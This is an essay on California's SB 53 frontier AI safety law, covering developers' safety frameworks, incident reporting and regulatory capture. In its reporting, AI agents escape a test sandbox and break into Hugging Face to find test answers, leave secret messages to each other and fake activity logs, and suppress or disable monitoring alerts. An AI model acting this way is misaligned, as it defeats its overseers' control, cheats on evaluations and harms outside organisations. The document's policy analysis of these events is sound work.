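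The legal change matters more. Anthropic now has two safety policies. The state can penalise the company for breaking the compliance framework, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a promise to know whether the state can enforce it. SB 53 still affects the voluntary policy in one way, because it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could break the law by falsely claiming to have run a test that only the voluntary policy promised, but probably not by deleting the promise.

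### The pledge to pause

Two months later, Anthropic dropped a promise from the voluntary policy. Since 2023 it had pledged to pause development if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version restrains Anthropic less but has it disclose more, relying heavily on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

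SB 53 probably did not apply to this change, because the pledge to pause was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic did not mention such a pledge when it introduced its compliance framework. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act gives no official the power to reject a justification, so "our competitors have not paused" would presumably be sufficient justification.

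The 30 days also seem to run from the date of the change, so a company could act on its new policy before the public saw it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to allow two weeks of outside testing before every release. On 1 March it deletes the promise and releases a model without that testing. It would have until 31 March to publish the new framework. Its transparency report, due at release, would have to summarise how far outside evaluators took part, so an attentive reader might notice sooner.

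Anthropic's prediction about disclosure has held up so far. The February rewrite was also public, since the press covered it the same month, but the law did not cause that coverage. Companies had been publishing frameworks for two years before SB 53 took effect, so the fact that they still do is only weak evidence that the law works. Stronger evidence would be a case where a developer wanted to stop publishing and the law prevented it.

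The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain danger lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of these changes may predate the act. Anthropic had argued in September 2025 that a law would stop competition from eroding safety programmes. SB 53 does this for disclosure, which it requires of every large developer, but it does nothing similar for restraint. Anthropic's new condition about competitors is an example of the pressure it had described.

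### The first alleged breach

SB 53 does prohibit companies from breaking a framework that is still in force. The first public accusation of this came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

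OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

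Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The second point is stronger, because a company that interprets its own rule just when the rule becomes inconvenient is hard to distinguish from one that is changing it. If OpenAI was changing the rule, it owed the public a revised framework and a justification. The argument about autonomy is harder to settle, because OpenAI has admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The state can do little to enforce a promise that depends on such a measurement.

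OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill, the exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes applies to false statements. The summary does not mention an exception for failures to follow a framework, though a court could consider good faith when setting a penalty.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a penalty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law only requires a company to follow a plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. Still, a year earlier the same accusation could have damaged only OpenAI's reputation.

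### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

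SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them count only if harm has actually occurred, partly because legislators narrowed the definition in September 2025.

The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents were looking for test answers rather than the weights.

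The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the intrusion resembles both. But the intrusion was far too small to reach the definition's minimums for casualties or damage.

The third is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion fits the loss-of-control part almost exactly, so whether it qualifies depends only on whether it caused such harm.

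The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found every part of this test uncertain.

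- **Deception.** In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This makes deception much easier to prove.
- **The evaluation exception.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad. The exception covers tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking ability.
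- **Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat, and the intrusion did limited financial damage and injured nobody. On the other side, a real attack by agents that had escaped their developer's control is better evidence of danger than a higher test score.

The state could reasonably have decided after the August findings that the fourth category applied. But Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services had already told legislators on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

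### Whether anybody filed a report

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it is not public whether it also voluntarily filed a report under SB 53. Cal OES's web page for the state's reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes submissions as confidential, so the public will have to wait for the state's first annual summary in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

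A report might not have revealed much anyway, because it has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena also object that the fourth category is circular, because officials often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has increased, until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same problem.

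SB 53 did not require any of the disclosures or investigations that followed the intrusion. The public learned about it because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure, Guru told legislators, and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations.

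Voluntary disclosure also has gaps. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, a hijacking the company had not disclosed. Anthropic argued in 2025 that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures. This case suggests that the argument applies at least as well to incidents as to frameworks, although Anthropic's blueprint that year did not propose incident reporting. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

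Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. This is plausible because the bill would have let the state act in more ways, but he was defending his own vetoed bill while running for Congress. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its call for more reporting is somewhat more persuasive because one co-author has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

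### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the intrusion and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

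Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests. The alleged deception is close to the false statements SB 53 prohibits, but the older laws also let him challenge the testing itself.

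The complaint describes conduct that might fit SB 53's fourth category better than the Hugging Face intrusion does. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is not public whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk or whether OpenAI reported it to the state.

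OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. Under SB 53 he could seek only civil penalties.

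## Is this regulatory capture or reliance on expertise?

Under SB 53, California can fine a company for violating a safety framework the company wrote itself. Critics can describe this as an industry getting the law it wanted, while defenders can describe it as a legislature recognising that developers knew more than it did about a new technology. Both could be right, so the dispute depends on what regulatory capture means and what would prove it.

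### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Established firms might ask for a licensing system, for example, because they can easily get licences and new competitors can't. According to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), most people who discuss capture in AI have this model in mind. Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency invited the accusation of capture, whether or not he wanted to keep competitors out.

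Later researchers extended the term "regulatory capture" to industries that win weak rules or avoid rules. Critics accuse AI laws of both kinds of capture. Someone might claim that SB 53 protects OpenAI by burdening start-ups, or by requiring so little of OpenAI, and these claims need different evidence.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate action caused the move. For example, a legislature might cut factory inspections from monthly to yearly after manufacturers complain. This would not be capture if yearly inspections would find everything that monthly ones did, or if the legislature was cutting its budget and would have reduced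 inspections without the complaints.

Wei and colleagues use a similar definition. Under it, a company can lobby hard and get everything it asks for without capturing the law, provided the law serves the public. Comparing texts and dates can therefore reveal influence but not establish capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the rules still help the public but less than they should.

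Industries can win over policymakers with favours, such as donations or the prospect of a job. They can also win over an entirely honest policymaker through information. Suppose a senator wants to know how long it takes to test a model for dangerous biological abilities. Only the developers have run such tests, and the one she asks describes its slowest test. As a result, her bill requires fewer tests. Nobody lied to her, and limits on gifts would not have helped because she received none.

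*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It adds that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise, but the dominant companies that supply it have interests of their own.

### Research on AI companies

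Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Britain and the EU. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies might influence policy and picked those most relevant to AI.

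| Channel | Interviews naming it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, and host dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers and supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts, or publicise only favourable ones |
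| Status | 7 | Benefit from policymakers' deference to engineers and admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored content and co-host events with news outlets |

Experts identified donations and gifts as important in only four interviews, so they were more worried about information than about favours. But the counts measure how many people mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a law on frontier developers. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors.

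*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a more critical view. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were influence over public discussion of AI, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The paper does not attempt to measure the extent of capture, so the total mostly reflects what journalists chose to report. Its definition of capture is also very broad, since a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily changed it.

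The same paper claims that the EU's general-purpose AI code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. That describes the third draft better than the final text, which partly restored those protections.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested one version of information capture, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. It counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. If companies were overwhelming officials with research, business comments should have cited the most sources.

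Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not reliably more likely than other groups to cite their own work.

These findings are evidence against information capture through public comments, as Tran and colleagues conclude, but companies can also explain technical points to officials in private, which a count of citations in public comments would miss. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual businesses did, so a company's own comment may understate what its industry submits on its behalf. None of the comments concerned the state bills.

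*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, another 2026 paper, examines a less visible kind of power, the ability to shape what legislators believe the public wants. It analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, looking for ideas from the industry about technological progress and the public interest. If legislators already share a company's view of the problem, the company has less need to lobby them, and lobbying records will show little of this influence.

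### The case for capture

The best argument that companies have captured AI law is that they set its agenda. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's had in effect set the agenda for regulation. By 2025, the leading developers' safety frameworks had been public for up to two years. Legislators who wanted to require frameworks could point to working examples, but they would have had to invent fixed safety standards. This gave the companies' approach an advantage even without lobbying. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation is often beneficial, so an agenda set by companies is not necessarily bad.

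A company can also keep a subject off the agenda. One interviewee complained that developers direct attention to some uses of AI and treat others, such as policing and surveillance, as somebody else's responsibility. SB 53 partly fits this complaint because it addresses catastrophes but not biased or intrusive systems. However, California has regulated chatbots and training data in other laws, so SB 53's narrow scope does not show that companies kept the Legislature from regulating anything else.

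A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because they would avoid new spending while their competitors had to meet the same standard. Anthropic described a similar effect favourably when it endorsed SB 53, promising "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A rule can favour some businesses and still be a good one, as when a requirement to refrigerate meat favours restaurants that already own refrigerators. Anthropic's competitive benefit is therefore a reason to examine the disclosure duty closely, but the duty may still be worth having.

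Economists call the more harmful version of this strategy "raising rivals' costs." The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that established firms can use it to charge more or expand their market share. SB 53 is a weak example because most of its duties apply to companies with revenues above $500 million, for which publishing documents is cheap.

OpenAI's August 2026 request for stricter monitoring and security is a better example. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI's new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty to match them would make competitors bear costs that OpenAI had already begun to pay. If such safeguards cost $100 million a year, they would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $50 billion, but about 17 per cent of the revenue of one earning $600 million. The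 smaller developer would still have full duties under SB 53.

There are reasons to doubt that companies are pursuing this strategy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because special interests could capture it, but also finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that large ones have more often exploited existing rules. One of Wei's interviewees thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

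An accusation of regulatory capture can also serve the people who make it. Wei and colleagues question whether some investors and executives who warn about capture are sincere, and cite research on Boston, where such warnings helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Another concern is that people move between advising governments and working for companies. Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the expert group whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53. Seven months later, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the company named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. He stepped down from the Trust to take the job, and now leads Anthropic's policy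 work and its relations with governments worldwide.

One of Wei's interviewees predicted in early 2024 that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry because of their connections. An expert who hopes for such a job may go easy on possible employers even if nobody offers a deal. Anthropic, which hired a leader of the group behind SB 53, had been the only frontier developer registered in support of the bill.

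Still, the known facts do not suggest that the job was a reward. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and when Cuéllar joined the Trust in January, the company said he would return to Stanford that summer to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

The report's content is better evidence on the question of capture. It favoured protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, although Anthropic had opposed such broad protection in 2024. It also expressed doubts about thresholds based on a developer's size, which Anthropic proposed a few weeks later. Cuéllar led the group with two other people, and the group published a draft for comment before finishing the report.

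More likely, Anthropic hired someone whose views on disclosure it already liked. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who sincerely agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This can affect policy without being corrupt. Cuéllar used to sit on California's Supreme Court and has worked in three presidential administrations, according to Anthropic. His experience and contacts now help Anthropic deal with governments, including those deciding how to regulate it.

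### The case for expertise

Legislators need to know things that only the companies can tell them. Even Anthropic found its own safety policy ambiguous when it first applied it, and officials who had never tested a model would probably have written worse rules. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, accepts in a policy brief that some of the necessary knowledge may be available only to people close to frontier development, but warns that letting private actors become the sole judges of it undermines public accountability.

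Expertise also gives companies an advantage in argument. The former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The companies know more of the facts and can always produce more. An official who relies on them may accept only true claims and still reach the conclusion the companies prefer.

SB 53 reduces this advantage a little because it requires developers to publish information about their models' risks and report certain incidents. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting and monitoring requirements for this reason. Although companies influenced SB 53, it may therefore make it harder for them to influence later laws in the same way. It would reduce their advantage more if developers did not write the summaries of their models' risks themselves.

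SB 53 also doesn't fit Stigler's model of capture, in which established firms use regulation to burden newcomers, because it puts its heaviest duties on the established firms. This is good evidence against the charge that the law protects OpenAI from start-ups, but the duties on OpenAI could still be too light.

Defenders can also point out that advocacy groups, not companies, sponsored SB 53. Some economists would find this unconvincing because of a pattern they call "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists campaigned for bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from the bans. The R Street Institute thinks that sincere campaigners can similarly persuade lawmakers that a danger from AI needs controlling, and that industry lobbyists can then adapt the resulting rules to suit themselves.

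The bootleggers-and-Baptists comparison fits SB 53 poorly. Bootleggers favor a ban because they gain from it, but the industry's trade associations opposed the bill and OpenAI lobbied against it. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on record that could have played the bootlegger, and it endorsed the bill late. The comparison may fit the federal proposals better, where OpenAI and Anthropic both want safety rules that come with some preemption of state law.

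Disagreement between developers also helps legislators. When one developer calls a rule unworkable and another accepts it, a legislator without technical training has a reason to doubt the first. One of Wei's interviewees called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it, but developers had no consensus in California or Illinois. Legislators lose some of this help when developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, broadly agree that a strong enough federal law should displace state laws.

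### Testing two provisions

Carpenter and Moss's test is easier to apply to one provision than to a whole law, but it still requires a view of the public interest. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Since safety frameworks and independent audits both aim to prevent harm, harm prevention is a reasonable standard for judging them.

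Whether the duty to publish a safety framework moved policy away from the public interest depends on what it is compared with. Before SB 53, developers could stop publishing frameworks whenever they liked, so the duty helps the public by that comparison and there is no capture. Compared with SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the duty is weaker, a change in the direction Anthropic had requested.

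Critics who use SB 1047 as their baseline must show that it would have protected people better. That is plausible, but Newsom and Anthropic both raised objections to the bill, and no court ever applied it, so its effectiveness was never tested.

The critic must then show that companies caused the retreat. They tried to, and OpenAI's opposition may have contributed to the veto. However, Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, and his experts then recommended disclosure. Nobody can say how much of the change would have happened without the companies. Even if the critic is right on every point, the result is weak capture, because a compulsory framework is still better for the public than an optional one.

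The audit clause, which SB 53 lost in September 2025, is a better candidate for regulatory capture. The governor's experts had recommended outside assessment, committee staff had argued for audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the audit requirement in Illinois a year later. Removing the clause spared developers a duty and left the public with less assurance. The main objection to the clause is that California had no rules about auditors, so a bad audit might create false confidence, but the 2030 start date left time to write those rules.

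The published letters contain no request for the deletion, so the evidence does not show who caused it. The case would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard if a developer or trade association privately demanded the deletion, but not if Newsom's staff wanted the audits removed because of their cost or the shortage of auditors. Letters or meeting notes from between the committee hearing on 16 July and the amendments of 5 September might show who was responsible.

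Judging whether the public lost when the audit requirement was deleted from SB 53 requires a guess about what Newsom would have done. If he would have vetoed a bill with audits, the realistic alternative to SB 53 without them was no law at all, and the public gained from the deletion even if the industry had asked for it.

### Safeguards

Publishing the wording that companies give legislators would make such questions easier to answer. California's committee analyses and lobbying reports provide part of the record, but nobody has to disclose a clause that a company suggested in a meeting.

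The leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill illustrates the benefit of public scrutiny. According to Hashim, within three days of the leak critics had identified the bill's main weaknesses and Anthropic had promised to revise the wording on preemption. Without the leak, lawmakers would have had to find these problems with far less help.

Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that disclosure alone could curb industry influence. One thought that making lobbyists report their meetings with policymakers would help only slightly. Companies could respond by making suggestions orally and leaving legislative staff to write them down.

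Federal agencies already keep a fuller public record. When they propose a rule, they generally have to invite comments and consider them, and most post the comments online. But commenters aren't guaranteed a change to the rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A policy executive at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a draft exists may be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Comments on a finished draft come too late to influence that stage.

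Another safeguard is to give the early work to independent experts. The EU had them write its general-purpose AI code, and California had them advise on legislation. Companies still had contact with these experts. Providers had their own workshops with the EU's experts, and Anthropic later hired Cuéllar, one of California's. Wei and colleagues suggest stricter limits on the jobs that officials can take after leaving government. If a two-year limit had applied to Cuéllar from the publication of the June 2025 report, he could not have joined Anthropic until June 2027.

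The drawback of such a limit is that few people understand frontier AI, and some of them might refuse to advise a state if it meant giving up private work for years. Wei and colleagues accept that governments have to balance these limits against their need for talent. Cuéllar's own research is among the sources they cite on advisory boards and public advocates as protections against capture. A lighter rule could let advisers take such jobs but require them to disclose any talks with the companies concerned.

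Governments also need their own experts but struggle to recruit them because private companies pay more. Mila's brief finds that the usual remedies are only partial. Secondments, in which companies and regulators lend each other staff, build expertise but raise the same concerns as other moves between government and industry. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, teach officials how the technology works but may give participants preferential treatment.

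Independent funding would help both regulators and evaluators. One of Wei's interviewees said that some government posts depend on outside money, which companies can help provide. Companies can withdraw voluntary grants but must pay taxes, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, argues that a tax on the AI sector would provide a steady source of money for oversight. It also describes Senator Mark Kelly's proposal for a fund financed by technology firms, though that money would go to workers, infrastructure and environmental projects. New York and Illinois already make large developers cover the cost of administering their laws. But a tax might make a regulator reluctant to restrain the industry, because the regulator's budget would grow with it.
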